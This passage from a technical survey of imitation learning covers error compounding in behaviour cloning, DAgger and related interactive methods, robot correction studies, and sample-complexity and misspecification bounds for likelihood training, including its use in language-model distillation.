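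For both drivers, the bound equals the actual loss. In both cases $\mu=1$, because a competent driver could steer out of the ditch on the next step, so the bounds differ only in $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$. The sloppy driver disagrees with the expert on about 0.99% of the steps in its own drives, which gives a bound of $1\times1{,}200\times0.0099$, or 12 points. The careful driver disagrees on only 0.1% of the expert's states, but it does the wrong thing on every step it spends in the ditch. This brings its error rate on its own states to 42% and its bound to 502 points.

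A small $\mu$ does not help a learner that has never seen a recovery. Spencer and colleagues illustrate this with three versions of their problem. If the expert can recover in one step, cloning can still lose $H^2\varepsilon$. If recovery takes $k$ steps, cloning can still lose $H^2\varepsilon$, while a learner trained on corrections loses on the order of $kH\varepsilon$. If recovery is impossible, every method can lose $H^2\varepsilon$. Corrections are therefore most valuable when the expert could fix a mistake but the recordings don't show how.

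### From the Forward algorithm to DAgger

To lower $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$, the learner needs expert labels in the states it visits, but those states change when its policy changes. Ross and Bagnell's *Forward* algorithm avoids this problem by training a separate policy for each step. It fits the first policy to the expert's actions at step 1. It then runs that policy for one step, records what the expert does at step 2, and fits the second policy to those records. Each policy trains on exactly the distribution of states it will meet in use, because the policies before it are already final. If an early policy tends to drift left, the later ones train on examples of the expert steering back. However, the one-minute drive would need 1,200 policies, trained in order, and the method gives nothing usable until the last one is ready.

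The paper's second algorithm, *SMILe*, produces a single policy by gradually shifting control from the expert to learned policies. At first, the expert chooses every action. In each round, the algorithm trains a new policy on the states that the current mixture visits, and moves a little probability from the expert to the new policy. With a mixing rate of $\alpha=0.1$, the expert still chooses 12% of the actions after 20 rounds. The algorithm then removes the expert and rescales the other weights, so the final policy picks one of the 20 learned policies at random at every step. The first learned policy, which trained only on the expert's states, has the largest weight, about 11%.

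*DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, is Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's replacement for both. Its simplest form works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and fit a first policy to the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states. Store the answers without executing them.
4. Add these labelled states to all the earlier data.
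5. Fit a new policy to the whole collection and return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation. Optionally, the expert can choose some of the actions in step 2, with a probability that shrinks each round, so that a poor early policy doesn't fill the data with states that later policies will never visit.

DAgger changes only the supervised learner's training data. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes how this teaches the learner to recover from mistakes. When the learner steers too close to the edge of the road, the next dataset includes the teacher's preferred action there. Keeping the old data prevents the learner from forgetting what it already knew.

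### Why the procedure works

The guarantee comes from online learning, a branch of theory about learners that must commit to a choice in each round before they see that round's loss. In round $i$ of DAgger, the learner commits to a policy $\pi_i$. The loss function for that round, $\ell_i(\pi)$, is the error rate of a policy $\pi$ on the states that $\pi_i$ visits. These loss functions shift from round to round in ways that are hard to predict, but a *no-regret* algorithm can cope with any sequence of losses, even one that an adversary picks. Over $N$ rounds it ensures that

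$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\underbrace{\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N}\;+\;\gamma_N$$

where the regret $\gamma_N$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows.

On the left, $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is the error rate of a policy on the states it visits itself, the $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ we wanted to control. On the right, $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the pooled data from all rounds. The average of the policies' own-state error rates therefore falls to about $\varepsilon_N$, and at least one policy is as good as the average. By the recoverability result, that policy performs at most about $\mu H\varepsilon_N$ worse than the expert. Ross and colleagues show that about $\mu H$ rounds are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, if each round collects unlimited data. Refitting to all earlier data is a no-regret algorithm when the loss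 is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), which is a second reason for DAgger to keep its old data.

The $\varepsilon_N$ in this guarantee covers a wider and stranger set of states than the $\varepsilon$ of the cloning bound, and a simple policy may not be able to fit the expert on all of them. Bagnell therefore states that either the supervised problem becomes too hard or one of the policies imitates well over the full horizon. The theory also doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Bagnell reports that the approach works remarkably well anyway, and later robotics groups' experience supports this, although it isn't a proof.

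### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, a platform game and handwriting recognition. In the racing game, Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated the steering on a track that floats in space, and the learner steered using a linear function of a 25 by 19 pixel image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. With plain cloning, extra laps from the expert did not help, because the laps were nearly alike and contained few recoveries. Bagnell reports that the cloned controller fell three to four times per lap. SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. Since the same kind of linear controller can drive the track without falling, cloning did not fail for lack of capacity.

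In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The learner saw only features of the image and controlled four buttons. Under the cloned policy, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never showed how to get free. The policy trained with DAgger learned to escape from such positions and reached an average distance of 2,980 units, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. When the expert also chose a share of the actions during data collection, and that share halved each round, the average rose slightly to 3,030, possibly because the early data then contained fewer examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

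DAgger gave a much smaller gain on the handwriting task. The learner read a word letter by letter, with its previous guess as one of the inputs. Accuracy was 82% when it ignored the previous letter, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. SEARN, an earlier iterative method, did about as well with its best setting. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, and the learner can still read the next letter from its image, so errors have little chance to compound.

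Bagnell also reports a more demanding use, in which a small drone imitated a human pilot's sideways velocity and flew through dense forest nearly as well as the pilot. It typically crashed when it dodged one tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next. More labels would not have fixed this, because the drone had no memory of the first tree.

### When some mistakes matter more than others

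DAgger weighs all disagreements with the expert equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the danger with a road beside a cliff. Once a car has gone over the edge, the expert is easy to imitate because it steers straight. A learner that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore agree with the expert on almost every step.

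The *AggreVaTe* algorithm trains the learner on the cost the expert would incur after an action, rather than on which action the expert chose. In each trajectory, the learner drives up to a randomly chosen step and tries some action. The expert then takes over and finishes the task, and the algorithm records the total cost from the trial action onwards. The next policy learns to choose actions after which the expert would finish at low cost. An action that leads over the cliff has a very high recorded cost, while a harmless difference in style adds almost nothing.

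AggreVaTe has a corresponding guarantee. After enough rounds, the learner's extra cost is at most $H$ times the average avoidable cost of its choices, calculated as if the expert took over after each one. But AggreVaTe needs costs that can be observed or estimated, and in its basic form each labelled action requires the expert to run to the end of the task. It can also choose badly when the expert can do things the learner can't. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road between cliffs and a long, safe one. The expert drives the narrow road safely, so its recorded cost is low and the learner chooses that road too. If no policy in the learner's class can stay on the narrow road, the learner eventually falls, even though it could have driven the long road safely.

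| Method | States it trains on | What the expert supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The expert's | Recorded actions | One policy |
| Forward | The learner's, one step at a time | Actions at that step | One policy per step |
| SMILe | Those of a mixture that shifts from expert to learner | Actions | A random mixture of policies |
| DAgger | The learner's, pooled over all rounds | Actions | One policy |
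| AggreVaTe | The learner's, up to a random step | The cost of finishing the task | One policy |

### What corrections cost

DAgger is easy to use when the expert is a program that can answer at any time, such as the Mario planner or a teacher language model. It is considerably harder to use with a human expert. Drivers steer partly by feeling how the car responds, but DAgger asks them to name a steering angle many times a second for a car that doesn't respond to their input. If their labels are poor, the learner will imitate them anyway. Spencer and colleagues describe this kind of labelling as cognitively challenging and impractical in many settings, and *RLIF* (2023) calls it unnatural for robots and other time-sensitive control.

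The expert must also be available in every round, whereas a set of recordings can be reused for any number of training runs. And the learner has to act before it is competent. In a video game a fall does no harm, because the game puts the kart back on the track, but a real car may be wrecked in the first round.

Whether corrections are worth their cost depends partly on whether we count individual labelled states or whole trajectories. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count states. They study a version of DAgger that asks about one state per round, and assume a deterministic expert that the learner's policy class contains. For a class of $B$ policies and $N$ labels, they bound the loss of this method by about $\mu H\log B/N$, compared with about $RH\log B/N$ for cloning, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The interactive method has the better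 guarantee as long as one interactive label costs well under $R/\mu$ times as much as one recorded action, a ratio that would be 1,200 on the 1,200-step road.

The measured advantage was far smaller than the bounds suggest. In four simulated walking and running tasks of 1,000 steps, the interactive method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels on several tasks, but did little better on the easier ones. For the simulated two-legged Walker, corrections looked worthwhile at about three times the cost of recorded actions. The bounds are worst-case limits, and cloning did much better on these tasks than its bound guarantees.

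### Human interventions on robots

Robotics groups have mostly dealt with the labelling problem by letting a person take the controls. In the variant called HG-DAgger, for "human-gated", the robot runs its policy while a person watches. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), which trains a model to fold clothes, the operator takes full control when the robot gets into trouble, guides it back to a workable state and then releases it. The operator's actions become training data. As the policy improves, the operator steps in less often, so the intervention rate indicates whether more data collection is worthwhile.

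Letting the operator take over removes much of the awkwardness of DAgger. The operator feels the effect of each correction and can stop a dangerous run before it does damage. But the data no longer fit the theory's assumptions, because labels exist only where the operator stepped in, and after a takeover the operator's own actions determine the next states. Early mistakes that the operator missed get no label. DAgger's no-regret guarantee therefore does not carry over directly, and the case for interventions rests on experiments.

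Several 2026 papers report large gains, often from few corrections. *FlowDAgger* (2026) adapts a robot model without changing its weights, using 5 to 20 intervention episodes for each of eight real tasks. Average success rose from 48% to 77%. On packing a toolbox, ten corrections raised success from 13% to 80%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model averaged 65%, though it did slightly better than FlowDAgger on stacking Jenga blocks and equally well on pushing a button. *Recova* (2026) reports a rise in mean success from 23.8% to 77.5% over four tasks. On one of them, drawing a mahjong tile, a person had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. These are too few episodes to give precise rates, but takeovers clearly became less frequent. *RoboPrompt* (2026) replaces full takeovers with occasional steering by the user. On three real tasks,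 success rose over successive rounds while the amount of steering fell or stayed about the same.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the choice of states from the effect of having more data. *DreamVLA* (2026) separates them in simulation. Its starting policy learned from 200 expert trajectories of a humanoid robot. Three rounds of DAgger brought the total to 800, and a comparison policy learned from 800 successful expert trajectories with no corrections. Each figure below is the success rate over 100 runs.

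| Training data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 expert trajectories | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| One DAgger round (400 in total) | 17% | 55% | 58% | 1% |
| Two rounds (600) | 30% | 54% | 62% | 7% |
| Three rounds (800) | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |
| 800 expert trajectories, no corrections | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |

Four times as much expert data made essentially no difference. On tasks 1 and 4, where the starting policy never succeeded, only corrections helped. On tasks 2 and 3, the advantage over the control was 6 and 12 points, too small to distinguish firmly from chance with 100 runs per policy. These results with a modern robot model follow the same pattern as the kart experiment. When the learner fails in states the expert does not visit, more expert data does not cover those states.

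Real robots show a similar gap in coverage. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) compared two robot models on folding garments, and neither succeeded even once after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone. Both improved substantially after human-gated corrections. The gain varied between tasks, depending on what the existing data already covered.

*Pixel-UMI* (2026) used an operator's corrections to improve a policy trained on human demonstrations. The robot's tasks were folding a box and hanging up a jacket, and its average progress through them rose from 7% to 51% after one round of corrections and to 80% after two. A policy that fails at the first stage of a task never reaches the second, so the first round yields few corrections for later stages. After each round, the policy gets further into the task and fails in new ways, which the operator can then correct.

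The same experiments tested which parts of a corrected run to keep. Training on complete runs, including the parts where the robot acted by itself, gave 80% after two rounds, compared with 70% for training on the operator's segments alone. Leaving the original human demonstrations out of the final training set gave 73%. The demonstrations still contributed indirectly, because the robot runs came from correcting policies that had first learned from them. Without that initial training, collecting successful robot runs on these tasks is often difficult.

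## When likelihood training is enough, and when it is not

The quadratic bound takes the learner's error rate as given, but an engineer usually has a number of recordings and wants to know how good a policy they will produce. Foster and colleagues answer that question for behaviour cloning with the log loss, its standard maximum-likelihood form. If the problem is realizable (the learner's class contains the expert's policy), their guarantee does not depend explicitly on the horizon.

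### A guarantee for whole trajectories

Let $\Pi$ be a finite class of $|\Pi|$ policies that includes the expert's, and let $n$ be the number of recorded trajectories. With probability at least $1-\delta$, log-loss cloning returns a policy with

$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big)\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between whole trajectories. The proof is the standard one for maximum likelihood, and it is short. Take any policy $\pi$ in the class and average the square root of its likelihood ratio over expert trajectories:

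$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^*}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau)}{\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}(\tau)}}=\sum_\tau\sqrt{\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau)\,\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}(\tau)}=1-\tfrac12D_H^2$$

Over $n$ independent trajectories, the product of these square roots averages $(1-\tfrac12D_H^2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nD_H^2/2}$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that $\pi$ fits the recordings at least as well as the expert's policy is also at most $e^{-nD_H^2/2}$. This probability is less than $\delta/|\Pi|$ for any policy whose squared distance exceeds the bound, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, maximum likelihood selects none of these policies. The number of steps does not appear because each trajectory counts as one draw from one distribution. For infinite classes, a measure of effective size replaces $\log|\Pi|$. It is roughly $d$ for a softmax policy built on $d$ fixed features.

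To turn this into a statement about reward, suppose the total reward lies between 0 and $R$ and the expert is deterministic. Let $\rho$ be the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once during a trajectory. It doesn't matter which of them is driving, because until the first disagreement both would have produced the same states. This lets the proof move from the expert's states to the learner's without multiplying anything by $H$. A trajectory with no disagreement earns both the same, and any other costs at most $R$. Foster and colleagues also show that $\rho\le4D_H^2$, which gives

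$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;R\rho\;\le\;4R\,D_H^2\;\le\;\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

For the 1,200-point drive, with a class of a million policies and $\delta=0.05$, the learner loses at most 168 points after 1,000 recorded drives and 17 after 10,000. If the drive were ten times as long and worth 12,000 points, the bounds would be the same share of the total, 14% and 1.4%. The older argument, which first bounds the error rate per step, gives $RH\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. Even without its constants, that is about 2,400 points for the 1,200-point drive after 10,000 recorded drives, or twice the drive's total.

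When the expert acts at random, the guarantee gains a second and usually larger term:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+R\log n\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices of action change its expected reward, summed over the steps. An expert who passes an obstacle on either side with equal success has $\sigma=0$. If $\sigma$ is 100 points, the first term is about 14 points after 10,000 drives, and halving it takes four times as many drives. Foster and colleagues prove that even a learner that can question the expert cannot, in general, avoid a term of order $\sigma/\sqrt n$. With dense rewards, $\sigma$ can be of order $H$, and keeping the loss below a fixed number of points then takes on the order of $H^2$ trajectories. If no single action changes the expert's expected total reward by more than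 a constant, on the order of $H$ trajectories are enough.

### Why the quadratic bound still stands

A learner with a fixed error rate per step can still lose on the order of $H^2\varepsilon$. The careful driver errs on 0.1% of the expert's states, so it disagrees with the expert at least once in 70% of drives. This makes $R\rho$ 839 points, while the actual loss is 502. But 10,000 recordings would very probably rule out this driver, because in the example above they limit $\rho$ to about 1.4%.

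The older argument combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. After $n$ recordings, a learner's average error rate can be as high as about $\log|\Pi|/n$, but only if its errors are concentrated in a few trajectories, each of which can lose at most $R$ in reward. Errors do the most damage when they are spread out, one per trajectory, but a learner that made errors this way at the same rate would disagree with the expert in up to $H$ times as many trajectories, which would be detectable from the recordings.

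A learner that minimises the number of wrong actions gets the same rate as one that minimises the log loss if all its policies are deterministic and it fits every recorded action exactly. If its error rate is $\varepsilon$ above the best possible, it can lose $RH\varepsilon$, whereas a log-loss learner that falls $\varepsilon$ nats short of the best fit loses only on the order of $R(\log|\Pi|/n+\varepsilon)$. This comparison somewhat favours the log loss, because its $\varepsilon$ is a total for the trajectory and the other is a rate per step. A shortfall of 0.001 nats per step adds up to 1.2 nats over 1,200 steps, which makes the bound vacuous. For the guarantee to hold as trajectories get longer, the fit at each step has to keep improving.

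The other two differences are the scale of the reward and whether the policy shares parameters across steps. A learner that picks a separate policy for each step from classes of $B$ policies has $\log|\Pi|=H\log B$, so the dependence on the horizon returns through the size of the class. Foster and colleagues give the following rates for deterministic experts, with constants and $\delta$ omitted.

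| | Parameters shared across steps | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward (total at most $R$, whatever the horizon) | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $HR\log B/n$ |
| Dense reward (up to 1 per step, so $R=H$) | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H^2\log B/n$ |

The lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, $|\mathcal S|H^2/N$ for $N$ trajectories, belongs in the bottom right cell. In their setting, the expert may follow a different table of actions at every step. With 100 states, two actions and 1,200 steps, $\log|\Pi|$ is then about 83,000. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, one table is enough, $\log|\Pi|$ is 69, and the loss grows linearly with $H$. Neural policies, including language models, nearly always share parameters across steps, so the left column applies to them.

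For stochastic experts, the two papers again seem to disagree, because one bounds the expected loss and the other studies bounds that hold with high probability. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that cloning loses at most about $|\mathcal S|H^2\log N/N$ on average over datasets, with no square root. A learner that copies the observed frequencies will sometimes beat a stochastic expert by luck, and in the average this offsets the datasets on which it does worse. Foster and colleagues show that the faster rate can't hold with high probability, and they doubt that it extends beyond small tabular problems.

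In the tabular case, knowing the transition probabilities helps the learner, even though querying the expert does not. Rajaraman and colleagues give a method that uses these probabilities. It copies the expert in the states it has seen and, elsewhere, chooses actions so that its state visits resemble the expert's. For a deterministic expert, it loses at most about $|\mathcal S|H^{3/2}/N$, and no method can do better than $|\mathcal S|H/N$ in the worst case.

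### What questions to the expert can add

With shared parameters and dense rewards, cloning already achieves the best rate that an interactive learner can guarantee over all policy classes. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $H/n$ that holds with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and recoverability $\mu=1$. For example, suppose one drive in $n$ is in fog, the fog lasts for all $H$ steps, and the two possible experts differ only in fog, where each wrong action loses a point. After $n$ drives, there is a 37% chance that the learner has never seen fog and has to guess, so its expected loss is about $0.18H/n$. Being able to ask the expert about any state it reaches doesn't help, because it can't make fog appear.

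DAgger improves on cloning when each step has its own policy. A log-loss version of DAgger replaces cloning's bound of $R\log|\Pi|/n$ with about $\mu\log|\Pi|/n$. When the steps share parameters, its bound is about $\mu H\log|\Pi|/n$, which is no better than cloning's unless $\mu$ is below 1. Li and Zhang's bounds favoured interaction because Li and Zhang count labelled states, and one recorded trajectory contains $H$ of them.

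Interaction can also help for reasons that have little to do with the horizon. In one two-step example from Foster and colleagues, the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, but a simple second action can correct any first action. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger only has to learn the correction, so the number of episodes DAgger needs does not grow with the rule's complexity. In another example, the learner could identify the expert at once by asking what it would do in a state it never visits. A learner that deliberately goes to that state finishes almost immediately, but cloning and DAgger both miss it. Foster and colleagues call these constructions somewhat contrived, but the examples do show that a bound in terms of $H$ leaves out some of what makes corrections useful on real robots.

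### Experiments with longer horizons

To check the theory, Foster and colleagues trained learners on expert trajectories with horizons of 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and BeamRider, an Atari game. They scaled the rewards so that the expert always earned about 1. The learner's loss barely changed with the horizon in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. The researchers suggest that longer trajectories helped because each one contains more labelled states.

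The text task used strings of three kinds of brackets. A small transformer learned to close all open brackets in the right order, and a second transformer of the same design learned from its outputs. With the number of training strings fixed, the second model produced more invalid strings as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task getting harder, which requires a more complex policy and so a larger $\log|\Pi|$. The norms of the expert's weights, which they use as a rough measure of complexity, also grew with length. In a simple driving game, both the norms and the losses grew much less. This fits their explanation, but weight norms measure complexity only indirectly, and the experiment doesn't exclude ordinary compounding of errors.

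In all of these tests the learner had the same architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. The Walker2d and BeamRider experts were also deterministic. The results are good evidence that long horizons alone do not make cloning fail. They don't show what happens when a small student imitates a large teacher, or when the expert sees something the learner does not.

### When no policy in the class matches the expert

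Rohatgi and colleagues study this misspecified case. Some error is now unavoidable, so they ask how much worse the learned policy is than the best one in the class. The *approximation factor* $C_{\text{apx}}$ is the multiplier in

$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big)\;\le\;C_{\text{apx}}\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big)+\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2(n)$$

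The last term shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but the first does not. If the best policy is at Hellinger distance $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ and rewards are between 0 and 1, then with plentiful data the loss in reward is at most on the order of $\sqrt{C_{\text{apx}}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$.

For the log loss, the factor grows in proportion to $H$. One of their constructions shows why. Suppose, for example, that the expert gives one fixed answer of 100 tokens to each prompt, and only two policies are available. Policy A answers perfectly except on a rare type of prompt, 0.1% of the total, where it gives each correct token a probability of 0.1 and so practically never gets the answer right. Policy B answers the rare prompts perfectly, but on another type, 23% of the total, it gets the first token wrong one time in five.

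| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the expert | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| Forward KL from the expert (nats) | 0.230 | 0.051 |

Maximum likelihood selects B, which gives 46 times as many wrong answers as A. On each rare prompt, A incurs 100 penalties of $\ln10$, or 230 nats in total, even though an answer can be counted wrong only once. If answers were 400 tokens long, A's forward KL would rise to 0.92 nats, while its share of wrong answers would stay at 0.1%. Maximum likelihood would then select B even if the type of prompt B is weak on made up 92% of prompts and 18% of B's answers were wrong.

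Rohatgi and colleagues show that the log loss has a factor of about $H\log W$ when the expert's probability for an action is never more than $W$ times the learner's. The factor also depends on the failure probability, but they remove that dependence by cross-validation. If no such $W$ exists, the factor can be infinite. When the expert is a teacher model whose probabilities are available, mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the student's inside the logarithm removes the dependence on $W$ but not the factor of $H$.

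A factor of order $H$ also remains for a much wider family of methods, those that choose the policy for step $h$ from the expert's behaviour up to that step and their own earlier choices. These methods must commit to a policy for step $h$ before they can account for what later steps will need. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a problem on which every such method has this factor, even with unlimited data. When each step has its own policy, the result covers every objective that sums per-token losses, as well as the interactive Forward algorithm. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other interactive methods could avoid the factor.

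This theorem is weaker than it first appears. The construction has no parameter sharing, and its best policy has a squared Hellinger distance of only $2^{-H}$, or about $10^{-30}$ for 100 tokens. An error a hundred times larger would still be undetectable. The two-policy example gives more reason for concern because its errors are large enough to matter, but it applies only to the log loss.

### Avoiding the factor of H, and what it costs

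The information needed to avoid the factor of $H$ is in the recordings. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt a method from statistics, the *ρ-estimator*, which compares every policy with every rival on whole trajectories:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi\big(r_i(\pi,\pi')\big),\qquad \psi(x)=\frac{1-\sqrt x}{1+\sqrt x}$$

Here $r_i(\pi,\pi')$ is the probability of recording $i$ under $\pi$ divided by its probability under the rival $\pi'$. The function $\psi$ replaces the negative logarithm and lies between −1 and 1, so a single recording cannot dominate the total. In the comparison of A with B, a rare prompt counts about 1 against A instead of 230, and each prompt of B's weak type counts 0.056 in A's favour. Averaged over all prompts, the rare prompts contribute 0.001 against A and the weak-type prompts contribute 0.013 for it, so the method picks A. In general,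 the method's approximation factor is a constant that does not depend on the horizon.

The method is hard to run on a large model. Each $r_i$ is a product of $H$ ratios, one per token, so the objective doesn't split into a sum over tokens. The method also needs an inner search for the strongest rival. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the teacher can take the rival's place, which removes the search, but the remaining problem is still hard to optimise.

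A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty entirely. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a simple language model with fixed features and a softmax output, which maximum likelihood can fit efficiently. They assume that *learning parity with noise* is hard, an assumption cryptographers also use in security proofs. The problem is to find a hidden subset of bits from examples of whether their sum is odd or even, when some of the answers are wrong. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor, or any factor up to a certain rate that grows more slowly than every power of $H$. No one has ruled out a factor such as $\sqrt H$. The result also does not cover learners that can see the expert's probabilities, as they usually can in distillation.

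More computing time allows a partial improvement. When there are two possible tokens, an algorithm that learns the sequence in blocks of $K$ tokens achieves a factor of order $H/K$. Its running time is polynomial for any fixed $K$ but rises steeply as $K$ grows.

### Is the factor of H an artefact of the metric?

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They measure both the learner's error and the best achievable error by forward KL over whole sequences, which they call joint KL. Let $G$ be the largest log-ratio between the expert's and a learner's probability for any token, and let all steps share one policy from a class of $B$. For any $\epsilon>0$, with high probability,

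$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\Vert\,\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}\big)\;\lesssim\;(1+\epsilon)\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\Vert\,\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\big)+\frac{(1+\epsilon)^2}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{(HG+1)\log(B/\delta)}{n}$$

The approximation factor is now a constant, and the horizon appears in the estimation error instead. Using a separate policy for each step adds only a factor of about $\log H$ to that error. Xu and colleagues conclude that the growth of the approximation factor under Hellinger distance is a "metric-induced artifact".

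The chain rule for KL explains how both theorems are correct. Joint KL equals the sum over steps that next-token training estimates and minimises, so going from steps to sequences adds no extra factor. Squared Hellinger distance has no such identity, and its sum over steps can be up to $H$ times its value for the sequence. For policy A, the sum over steps is 0.137 and the value for the whole answer is 0.002, because the sum counts each spoiled answer again at every token.

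We can also derive one result from the other. Suppose data are unlimited, let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximum likelihood picks, and let $\bar\pi$ be the policy in the class closest to the expert in Hellinger distance. Then

$$D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*})\le\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\Vert\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi})\le\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\Vert\mathbb{P}^{\bar\pi})\le(2+H\log W)\,D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\bar\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*})$$

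The first inequality always holds. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the smallest KL in the class, and it gives the constant factor of Xu and colleagues. The third is a known inequality for distributions whose ratio is at most $W^H$, and it introduces the factor of $H$. Using joint KL avoids the third inequality and its factor of $H$, but the horizon can still enter through the size of the best achievable KL.

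In the two-policy example, maximum likelihood has a perfect approximation factor of 1 under joint KL, since B has the lower KL. But the learner still gives wrong answers to 4.6% of prompts, when it could have done so for only 0.1%. If correct answers are rewarded, this error lowers the learner's reward. Xu and colleagues are right that the factor depends on the metric, but the lost reward is the same whether the factor is computed with KL or Hellinger distance.

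The conversion to reward has the same gap. Xu and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that joint KL bounds the worst-case loss in reward at the same square-root order as squared Hellinger distance. For policy B, this gives a limit of 16%, which is valid but doesn't show that another policy in the class loses only 0.1%. If every policy gives zero probability to something the expert does, however rarely, the best achievable KL is infinite and there is no guarantee. Xu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that $G$ is finite. Even then, the best KL can be about $HG$ times the best squared Hellinger distance, and they acknowledge that it typically grows with sequence length.

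The linear estimation error is real too, when the measure is KL. Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $HG^2\log B/n$ for policies chosen separately at each step. Their extension to shared policies bounds only the total error, without separating estimation from approximation. The fog example isolates the estimation error for a shared policy. Suppose there are two possible experts, one that turns left in fog 75% of the time and one that does so 25% of the time. A learner that picks the wrong expert has a joint KL of $0.55H/n$, but its squared Hellinger distance can't exceed $2/n$.

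Joint KL has a practical advantage when the expert is a teacher model, because one can estimate it by scoring the teacher's responses with both the teacher and the student. If the estimate is 0.02 nats per response, Pinsker's inequality implies that the student's expected reward is at most 0.1 below the teacher's for any reward between 0 and 1, even if the student's model class does not contain the teacher. A large value is harder to interpret, because the student may produce many bad responses or may just assign very low probability to a few of the teacher's.

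Xu and colleagues prefer the horizon to appear in the estimation error because more data can reduce that error. But more data does not help with the choice between A and B, and only makes it more certain that maximum likelihood selects B.

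## Why continuous control is harder to imitate

When actions are tokens or buttons, a cloned policy can match a deterministic expert's choice exactly. Steering angles and motor torques are real numbers, so an exact match almost never happens. If the expert steers at 0.2000 and the learner at 0.2001, the squared Hellinger distance between their actions is 2, its maximum, the same as if the learner had made a much larger steering error. Foster and colleagues' guarantee limits how often the learner and expert disagree, so it doesn't help when they disagree at every step.

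*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a regression problem. A learner sees $n$ exact values of an unknown function whose slope is at most 1. It can estimate the function to within about $1/n$, but its estimate at a new point still differs from the true value with probability 1. Rounding actions to a grid would make exact agreement possible again, but the rounding error can compound. More data can shrink the errors but not eliminate them, so the outcome depends on whether the environment amplifies or dampens small errors.

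### When small errors fade and when they grow

Suppose a cart's distance from its track changes according to $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t$. The expert starts at $x=0$ and stays there by always choosing $u=0$. Learner A always chooses $u=0.01$, and learner B chooses $u=0.01+0.2x$. The recordings of the expert contain only $x=0$, where both learners are wrong by exactly 0.01. When the learners control the cart, each step multiplies A's deviation by 0.9 and B's by 1.1, then adds 0.01 to both.

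| Steps | Deviation of A (factor 0.9) | Deviation of B (factor 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 11.6 |

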